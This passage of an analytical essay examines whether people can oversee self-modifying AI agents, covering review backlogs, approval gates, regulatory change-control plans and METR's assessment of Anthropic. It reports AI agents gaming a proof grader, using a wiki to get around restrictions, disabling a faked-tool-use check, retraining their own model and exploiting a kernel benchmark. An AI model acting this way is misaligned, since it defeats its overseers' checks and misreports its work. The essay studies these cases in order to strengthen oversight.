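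Those tests would need more than ten questions. An agent that responds unsafely one time in ten would pass a ten-question test about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. With 50 questions, it would pass about 0.5% of the time. The testers would also need to record refusals separately from failed attempts, because an agent that fails at a harmful task may still have been willing to do it. They would need to include harmless requests to catch an agent that had started refusing everything. Saved skills need testing on later tasks, as *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) does, because a skill can be harmless in the task that produced it but harmful in another.

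The testers would have to run all of this on copies of the agent and then discard the copies. Otherwise the agent might store its answers to the harmful requests as experience, and the safety test would create another untested version.

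## How changes could come faster than people can check them

Testing each saved version of a system takes time, and the system may have changed again before the results are in. Hyperagents (Zhang et al.) warns that systems able to modify themselves in open-ended ways could "evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". It adds that safeguards such as isolated test environments may become strained, or even infeasible, as these systems grow more capable.

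The researchers raise this as a possibility and did not measure it. In their experiments, people could check the changes afterwards because the researchers had logged and published the prompts, code changes and results. Whether the warning comes true for a system in use depends on how long checking takes and what the system is allowed to do in the meantime.

### How long the oversight cycle takes

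To stop a bad change, people have to notice it, evaluate it, decide what to do and act. They can notice it immediately if the system logs its changes and somebody is watching the log. If the operator reads the log once a week, a change made just after one reading goes unnoticed for seven days.

Evaluation can take much longer. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Both periods are for whole new models, and a shop would spend much less time checking a one-line lesson about dates. They also show how much time the company allowed, which may be less than a thorough test needs.

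A formal decision can take months, even though an engineer can make a decision in minutes. The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure called a 180-day supplement for approving changes to medical devices in its strictest category. It also has a "real-time" version for minor changes, in which the agency and the manufacturer review the change in a meeting.

People can act quickly once they know about a problem. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in the newsletter *Import AI 472* how researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were using the wiki to share answers to a task. The agents' activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened.

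An improver can work much faster than any of this. One hyperagent became far too lenient at reviewing papers. Its memory file recorded the bad result and, less than three minutes later, described the stricter criteria the hyperagent had written in response. The hyperagent still had to test these criteria, but a computer can start that test immediately.

Suppose the operator of a customer-service agent needs a day to notice a change, two days to test it, and half a day to decide and switch it off. If the agent makes 40 changes a day, it will make another 140 in the 3.5 days the operator takes to deal with the first.

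People can fall behind because a change does damage too quickly, there are too many changes, or the changes are too hard to understand. Hiring more reviewers helps with the number of changes but does little about speed or difficulty.

### A shortcut that spread in 27 minutes

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference where one bad idea spread before anyone read the complaints about it. According to Clark, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 problems, from simple exercises to unproved conjectures. Their instructions forbade cheating. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system put it in a library that every agent could read.

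The simulation began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that it could trick the grader into accepting a proof by redefining the notation, apparently because this turned a hard statement into a trivial one. The trick spread through the library and later through messages between agents. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

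Nine agents used the trick readily. Another five hesitated at first, but used it after seeing cheating agents claim problems that the five were still working on honestly. The largest group, 62 agents, never learned that the trick existed.

The remaining 24 refused to cheat and objected. Some filed bug reports or proposed fixes to the grader, one posted a public protest, and one announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody monitored the complaints channel during the simulation, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

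The agents' weights didn't change, but the library worked like a shared collection of skills, so an entry from one agent changed what others did. An operator who checked the library every evening would have found the problem hours too late, no matter how many reviewers they had.

However, nobody tried to keep up with these agents, so the case doesn't show that an attentive person would have failed. The agents' pace was also a warning sign. They solved about 0.65 problems a minute before the trick and 1.26 a minute after it, although the remaining problems were presumably harder. An alarm that paused the grader when the pace doubled might have limited the damage. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that the paper is a case study and not a benchmark, so it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

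### How a backlog grows

Suppose a system proposes a changes a day and reviewers can check r of them. If a is larger than r, the backlog after t days is

backlog = (a − r) × t

and a new change has to wait backlog / r days for its turn. The table uses 40 changes and 25 reviews a day.

| Day | Changes so far | Reviewed | Waiting | Wait for a new change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.6 days |
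| 10 | 400 | 250 | 150 | 6 days |
| 30 | 1,200 | 750 | 450 | 18 days |
| 100 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60 days |

If a system makes 15 more changes each day than people can check, the wait for a check grows every day, even if the system never speeds up.

Reviewing 40 changes a day would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it. At 50 a day, reviewers would need 15 days to clear the 150 changes waiting on day 10.

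Reviewers also need some spare capacity, because changes don't arrive evenly and a team that can only just handle the average number will fall well behind. In the simplest model from queueing theory, changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. The average time from proposal to finished review is then 1 / (r − a) days, where r is the average number of changes the team can review per day and a is the average number that arrive. If the team can review 25 changes a day, this time is about five hours when 20 arrive per day, one day when 24 arrive, and ten days when 24.9 arrive.

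Changes can also interact. With n changes there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 changes have 190 pairs and 40 have 780. Suppose an agent that pays bills learns that the bank's website rejects payments above $1,000, and starts splitting large bills into smaller payments. It also stores a rule that payments below $1,000 need no confirmation from the owner. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent pay a bill of any size without asking the owner.

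Reviewers have less work than the number of pairs suggests, since most changes are unrelated and reviewers can test the current system with all 20 changes in place. Such a test would expose the problem above if it included one large bill, but reviewers would have to think of including one. A review that looks at one change at a time would miss the problem.

### When a change is too hard to understand

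Even if a system makes only one change a month and reviewers finish checking it on time, they can reach the wrong conclusion if they can't tell what the change does. For example, a hurried reviewer could easily have approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's edit that disabled the check for faked tool use, because the edit's comments made it look like routine work.

Changes to a model's weights are even harder to check, because people can't judge them by reading them. Reviewers also can't count on a model's own account of its reasoning, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

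More time helps people check a complicated change, but it helps much less when nobody has a method for working out what the change does. People can then refuse the change or accept a risk they can't estimate well.

### Nothing takes effect until someone approves it

The simplest objection to this argument is that the operator can install an approval gate, which keeps every change out of use until a person has approved it. The system can then change no faster than its reviewers can check. If it proposes 40 changes a day and reviewers can check 25, it adopts at most 25 a day, and the rest wait without affecting customers.

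Reviewers would approve at most 62.5% of the proposals, but the loss may be smaller than that suggests, because they could start with those that did best in automatic tests and let the weakest expire. Some delays would still cause problems, because the system tested each proposal on the version it was running at the time. If a proposal waited six days while reviewers approved up to 25 a day, as many as 150 other changes could have gone into use, and the proposal might need testing again.

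The logic of this objection seems sound to me. A system can't outpace human review if every change must pass it, reviewers do it carefully, and the operator never switches it off. Anyone who claims that such systems will escape oversight therefore has to explain why one of these conditions would fail.

### Why people might not wait

Waiting for review costs the operator money. Suppose a change would save a shop $100 a day, so a six-day wait costs $600. Suppose also that using the change at once carries a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage before anyone reviews it. The expected damage is $500, so using the change at once is slightly cheaper on average. If the chance is 2%, the expected damage is $1,000 and waiting is cheaper.

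A sensible operator might therefore let minor changes through and hold back any that could do serious harm. But the operator has to estimate the risk before the review that would reveal it. Some of the damage may also fall on customers or strangers, so the operator's own accounts would understate the harm from moving too fast. Competitors add pressure to skip the review, since one that does so gets its improvements six days earlier.

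This reply gives a reason to expect that some people won't try to keep up with a self-changing system, and the reported cut in OpenAI's testing time fits this. It doesn't show that people are unable to keep up, though the difference may not matter much to a customer or a bystander.

### How reviewers come to approve by habit

A person who reviews 25 changes in an eight-hour day has about 19 minutes for each. If one change in 100 is harmful, that person sees a harmful one about every four working days. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time and might be praised for working quickly.

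On paper, a person would still have approved every change. To test whether reviewers actually catch bad changes, the operator could secretly plant some known ones and count how many are caught. If reviewers caught only 12 out of 20, they would be stopping roughly 60% of changes like those. The planted changes have to resemble the bad changes the system really makes, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what those look like.

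The strength of this reply depends on how many changes people are asked to approve. They probably won't approve a major retraining of the model out of habit if it happens twice a year, but they may well approve the thirtieth small edit of the afternoon that way. This is another reason to reserve approval for the changes that matter most, since asking people to approve everything can make them check each change less carefully.

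### Changes that nobody recognises as changes

An approval gate covers only the changes its designers thought of. In Irregular's experiment, an agent asked to fix a faulty application retrained the model it ran on. An operator who required approval for new models but not for ordinary bug fixes could have missed this if the software treated both as the same kind of update.

The German wiki is a harder case because the new information lay outside the system. Clark explains that OpenAI's agents were meant to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to use their read access to post on the wiki, where they pooled results and shared techniques for getting around their restrictions. An agent that read those posts could do things it might not have managed alone. No file in its scaffold had changed, so a gate requiring approval for changes to the system's files would not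 have been triggered.

Whether the wiki made these agents self-extending is debatable. It worked as a shared memory if later agents could use what earlier ones had posted, but the posts were about a particular task and may have been useless for anything else. Either way, the incident shows that a system's memory can extend to places its operator doesn't control.

Operators can find changes sooner by looking for them instead of waiting for the system to report them. Each night, a program can compare every file, permission and weight with the last approved version and list what has changed. To detect the influence of outside sources, such as a wiki, operators can compare the system's behaviour with that of a frozen copy that can't read those sources. If both can read them, both may change in the same way.

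This reply is the strongest of the three because a company can't send a change for approval if nobody knows the change exists. It can, however, decide to accept delays and measure whether reviewers are paying attention.

### Limiting and undoing changes

Operators can reduce what they have to check by limiting what the system may edit and what its code can access. Zhang and colleagues kept some parts of Hyperagents fixed and ran all the code their agents wrote in containers with a restricted workspace and no general internet access. They also limited time, memory and computing power.

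These limits also have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues say that the fixed parts restrict how far the system can improve, and they suggest letting later versions change how the system selects and evaluates agents. That would remove two of the protections that make the present system fairly easy to follow. Systems in practical use also sometimes need internet access. An agent that books meeting rooms or answers emails has to connect to other people's computers, and each connection is a possible route around the limits.

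Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is quick if the operator saves a complete copy after each change, and it lets people correct a mistake that every review missed. But suppose reviewers approve 25 changes a day, and a bad one goes into use on day 4 without anyone noticing until day 10. Going back to day 4 would discard about 150 later changes. Removing only the bad change keeps the others, but some of them may depend on it or repeat its fault.

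Rollback also can't recall an email the agent has sent or recover money it has refunded. An operator can reduce such damage by trying each new version on a small share of customers first. But if only 1% of customers use it for a week, a fault that affects one customer in 10,000 may not appear.

### Letting AI systems do the checking

Automated review can keep up with more changes than people could check. Suppose two of a system's 40 daily changes are bad, and an AI auditor does about as well as Wang, Zhang and Shao's, catching three-quarters of the bad changes and wrongly flagging 6% of the others. It would flag about four changes a day, one or two of them bad, and people could study all four carefully. But it would also miss about one bad change every two days, and no person would look at that change.

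A second auditor that caught three-quarters of the mistakes the first one missed would reduce the bad changes that get through to about one every eight days. But two auditors built on the same model may well miss the same mistakes, in which case the second would add little.

Inbenta's *Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician Tackles Unsolved Problems and Sets New Benchmark Record* reports that the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby used DeepMind's system to settle an open problem after one of its reviewing agents found a flaw in the first attempted proof. It also describes two ways this automated review could fail. The agents could agree on a subtly flawed argument because the writing agent had learned to please the reviewer, or they could disagree forever.

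A self-extending system could develop the first of these faults if it keeps whatever its auditor accepts. It might learn to write changes that pass the audit, just as a system learns to score well on a weak test. The operator can make this less likely by hiding the auditor's comments from the improver and having people review a random sample of accepted changes. These reviews would also help the operator estimate how much the auditor misses, as long as the reviewers can recognise a bad change themselves.

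### Improving people and AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of building systems that improve themselves and then trying to check the results. Foerster also worked on Hyperagents.

Weston and Foerster propose that people and AI work together to choose problems, design tests, plan and run experiments, and study failures. The AI would learn from human guidance, and people would understand more with the AI's help. They argue that this would be safer because people could steer the work at every step. They also expect it to be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things.

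The proposal helps most with the difficulty of understanding changes. A person who helped design an experiment and saw three versions of it fail knows far more about the result than a reviewer who receives it at the end. The proposal helps less with the number of changes, because a person can take part in only a limited number of projects at once.

Weston and Foerster's claim about the speed of joint research is the weaker part of their argument. It rests on AI being too immature to improve itself fully, yet they also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. As that happens, a developer could get faster results by leaving people out, and would again be under pressure not to wait for them. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unknown how much slower or faster joint research would be. It also discusses AI research as a whole, so a shop whose agent saves lessons overnight would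 need a simpler form of the idea, such as having the agent explain each week's lessons to a member of staff and ask which ones are wrong.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Medical regulators have already had to decide how to handle software that keeps changing. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without further authorisation.

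The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

Suppose a company sells software that detects broken bones in X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the model every three months on new images from the same types of scanner. Before each release, the company would test the new version on separate images from several hospitals. The new version would have to find at least as many fractures as the previous version, without raising more false alarms than the plan allows. If it fails and the company can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the company must record the failure and leave the change out.

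The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the latest version and the original. The comparison with the original would reveal a slow decline that the other could miss. If each update is allowed to score one point lower than the last, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing.

The FDA says it will consider plans that cover changes software makes automatically, without a person involved in each one, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what these updates can do. In effect, the agency reviews the acceptance test once, and its capacity to review changes no longer limits how many are made.

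This works because the agency knows roughly what changes to expect. It recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on new X-rays can meet those conditions, but letting a system write any tool that seems useful can't. The manufacturer generally has to make another submission to change the plan, so this arrangement would not allow a system to loosen its own acceptance test. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

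The FDA has authorised predetermined change control plans through all three of its main review routes, Healthcare Dive reports. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is final, but its recommendations are not binding. An international group of regulators has also agreed on principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

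The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for advice on how to assess the devices' risks, test the devices before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice.

### The EU's rule for systems that keep learning

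The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. These systems have to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

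The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes. It also treats a system as new after a change that might affect its compliance, such as a different operating system or software architecture.

A program that ranks job applicants could keep learning without a new assessment if its provider had stated in advance how the ranking could adjust as employers used it, and the original assessment had covered that adjustment. If the program wrote itself a tool for searching applicants' social media, the provider would probably need a new assessment, because nobody had planned for the tool and it could affect the program's compliance. An agent that rewrote its own architecture every night might need a new assessment after each rewrite, so in practice its provider would have to hold the changes back.

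The EU rule is not yet a working model like the FDA's, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The amending law of July 8, 2026 appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the law moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, has until August 2, 2028.

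Types of system already on the market when the rules begin to apply also get a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this period lasts only as long as the design stays the same. A system that redesigned itself could therefore end its own grace period, and its provider might not realise this unless someone was tracking the changes.

Many of the agents most likely to extend themselves fall outside both sets of rules. An agent that fixes software or answers a shop's customers is usually neither a medical device nor a high-risk system under the AI Act, so neither the FDA plans nor Article 43(4) requires an approval gate for it. The company that runs the agent mostly decides whether to have one.

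## Why outsiders struggle to verify a developer's claim

The company that runs an agent usually holds the only full record of what the agent has changed. Everyone else sees the questions they ask, the answers they get and the company's account of what happened in between. If the company announces that its agent has learned to improve itself, an outsider can often find out whether the agent has got better, but finding out why is much harder.

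### Six explanations for one rising score

Suppose a tester outside the company gives a customer-service agent 100 questions on May 1, and it answers 60 correctly. On June 1 it answers 72 out of 100 correctly. The company says the agent spent the month improving itself. Self-improvement would explain the rise, but so would several other things.

| Explanation | What the tester can do | What the company's records could add |
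|---|---|---|
| Chance | Ask many more questions | Scores from the company's own tests |
| Leaked questions | Use questions nobody has seen | Whether the old questions were in the training data |
| More computing per answer | Compare response times and charges | How much computing each answer used |
| A new base model that nobody announced | Look for changes in knowledge and style | Which weights were running, and who trained them |
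| Staff edited the prompts | Almost nothing | Who wrote each edit |
| The agent extended itself | Rule out some of the others | What the agent changed, and when |

Chance is the simplest to deal with. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.066

so a gain of 0.12 is about 1.8 standard errors. If the agent had not changed at all, luck would produce a rise this large about 4% of the time. But a tester who followed 20 unchanged products would see at least one such rise about half the time, and that product might be the one that makes the news.

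With 1,000 questions on each date, the same rise would be 5.7 standard errors, too large to plausibly be luck. However, the tester would have to ask the extra questions in May. Once the company has replaced the May version, the tester has only those first 100 answers as evidence about it. Even if the June version still scored 72% on a million questions, the rise would be only about 2.4 standard errors.

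To guard against leaks, the tester could write 200 questions, split them at random, and use half in May and half in June. The halves would be about equally hard, and nobody at the company could have seen the June questions before then. This works only once, because the company's servers receive every question the tester sends.

Extra computing often shows up in the response time or the bill. An agent that takes three times as long to answer is probably doing more work, though faster chips could let it do more work in the same time. After a switch to a new base model, the agent might suddenly know about recent events or make different mistakes. These signs suggest that the weights changed, but they don't reveal who changed them. In Irregular's experiment, an agent retrained its own model, but the application's users would have noticed the same improvement if an engineer had done it. Even technical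 proof of which model produced an answer wouldn't show who had changed the model.

Prompt edits by staff are the hardest explanation to rule out. The meeting-room agent, for example, learned to give dates as year, month, day. If an engineer types that line into the agent's memory, the model receives exactly the same input as if the agent had written it, so it gives the same answers with the same probabilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell the two cases apart by questioning the agent. They need a record of who wrote the line, and the company keeps that record.

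Outsiders can test a developer's claim better when the product keeps a separate memory for each customer. A tester can open two accounts, give one a month of ordinary work and leave the other idle. If only the busy account improves, the cause is unlikely to be a new model, a new prompt or extra computing that every customer received. The comparison fails if all the agents share a library, as SkillClaw's do, because both accounts would improve.

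### A claim that outsiders could check

In February 2025, outsiders took less than a week to correct a claim by the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. Sakana had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, which are small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) describes how the system kept a log of its optimised kernels and combined kernels from that log in a final stage. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard program for building neural networks.

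Users of the social network X soon found that the system made training slower. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, found a subtle error in Sakana's code and pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a way to cheat. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised and promised to revise its paper.

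Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how a kernel can pass this sort of test without doing any work. The test reads the kernel's "output" from a region of memory that still holds a correct answer from an earlier calculation. The kernel also runs very fast because it does nothing. NIST, the US standards institute, advises evaluators to consider such loopholes because models may have learned to exploit them during training.

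Outsiders could check Sakana's claim because they had the kernels and the code that tested them. A kernel also has one exact job, so anyone with a suitable processor can run it, check its answer and time it. Outsiders didn't need Sakana's permission or any knowledge of how the system had produced the kernels. If Sakana had sold the system as an online service and published only the speeds, outsiders might have doubted a 100-fold gain, but they would have had no code to examine.

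A faulty test misled Sakana's own researchers, and there is no sign that the company lied. An honest developer of a self-extending system could make the same mistake. Clark also notes that only some of the kernels were bogus.

### Reasons to claim too much or too little

A company that says its AI improves itself can expect attention and perhaps investment. Claiming a 100-fold gain attracts more attention than claiming a 10% gain. Sakana had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

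Anthropic has published results from an internal test of how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Outsiders could not repeat the second result at the time because the model had not been released. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public.

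The timing doesn't make the figures wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that one of them, an eightfold rise in the amount of code each engineer contributes, is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

Loose wording can make a figure impossible to test. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain. It could mean that AI helps the company as much as if all its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. A fourfold gain in some narrower measure, such as the amount of code written, could still be real, so an outsider has to know the definition before looking for evidence.

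Admitting to self-improvement can also trigger new obligations or limits for a developer. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the provider of a system that redesigned itself might need a new assessment. Developers also set limits for themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. A company just below such a threshold has a reason to be careful about how it describes its progress.

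Both incentives can affect the same sentence. Cotra quotes Anthropic's share-offering document, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The phrase might appeal to investors who hope for rapid progress, and it also gives the company some protection if investors later complain that they weren't told about the risk.

Developers can have good reasons to withhold the evidence outsiders would need to check their claims. A full record of what an agent learned at work would include its customers' private business. A useful improvement to the scaffold may be a page of text that a competitor could copy in minutes. And if rapid self-improvement is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would be reckless. But outsiders can't tell from the omission alone whether the developer had a good reason for it.

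### What Anthropic's public reports left out

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. More fundamentally, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs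 of acceleration.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. That last piece of evidence is available only for a released model. If an unreleased model had automated part of Anthropic's research, the public could not have found out by using it.

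Anthropic's August report has a public and a private version. In the public version, according to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. It had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private one, which METR read. The private report put the central estimate of the acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

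METR's criticism seems fair. Anthropic's own threshold is a factor of two, and "less than two" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, so a reader of the public version could not tell whether the company was far from the threshold or almost at it. Still, Anthropic did disclose that its confidence was falling, and it privately saw reasons its estimate could be too high as well as too low.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

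### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The fullest outside check of a developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. It is a high-access assessment, in which Anthropic opened internal data and staff to METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. METR's staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, and their combined hours roughly equalled those of 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

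Earlier reviews were based on less information than METR's November assessment. For a September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the text, which METR then approved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. For the November assessment, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse requests for information and redact non-public information, but METR could say when a redaction mattered.

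METR used Anthropic's records of its unreleased models' scores rather than testing the models itself. It also used the dates when most employees had gained access to them. Those dates matter because an unreleased model can help with research for months while the public still sees the previous one.

The main results put the new pace as a multiple of the old one.

| Evidence | Pace compared with before |
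|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The overall judgement compares the pace of progress in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would gain in one year what used to take almost two. Most of the METR team shared this judgement, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

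The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. Changing how the analysis treats task difficulty gives the wider range, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, there is hardly any acceleration.

The index is also hard to check because it is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its contents can change. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that all the earlier scores on the chart shifted slightly. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to the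 tests it uses internally, which would inflate its scores. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The second explanation conflicts with the suspicion of heavy tuning, and the published evidence doesn't show which is right.

### What inside access changed

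Access did help METR assess some of the rival explanations. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Public models alone would have left that explanation open, but including the most recent unreleased ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

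Training compute is an even clearer example. Forecasting AI Futures suggested that Anthropic might have trained Mythos Preview with more computing power than the usual trend would predict, in which case the jump in ability might be temporary. The author could not find reliable figures to test this. METR, which had access to Anthropic's figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

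METR found it much harder to say how much of the acceleration came from AI. It guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

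On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI added 0.8 times the old pace, and the pace without it would have been 1.2 times the old one. If the pace had risen only to 1.3 times the old one, the same share would mean that AI added about a quarter of the old pace. The 80% figure alone could therefore describe very different amounts of help from AI.

Staff gave a much larger number in informal Slack polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. EconoTimes reports that METR gave the polls limited weight because respondents had not thought much about their answers. The polls also asked staff about their individual work, not the company's overall progress.

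Controlled experiments on AI's contribution are also difficult. METR (2026) found that software developers in early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. When METR later tried to repeat the measurement, it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

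### What the redactions removed

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason METR reported without endorsing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

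The redactions make it hardest for outsiders to check the claim that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration. They can examine the benchmark trend and dispute its fit, but METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

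METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter. But it would have let other researchers argue for a different interpretation.

METR's independence also matters to readers who have to trust its judgment. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, and none of it suggests that the estimate is biased. But a reader who doubts an evaluator can normally check the evidence, and here most of the best evidence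 is missing.

The missing evidence matters because people are already drawing large conclusions from the assessment. Cotra thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That is possible, but METR's figures alone don't establish it. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR used the average pace over 2024 and 2025, and warned that Anthropic's progress in that period may have been unusually slow. If it was, progress at twice METR's baseline could still be less than twice the policy's baseline.

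### What carries over to a running system

METR studied a company that uses AI to help build new models. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and it did not test whether any deployed Claude model changes itself. The assessment is therefore no evidence for runtime self-extension, but an outsider checking a claim of self-extension would face many of the same problems.

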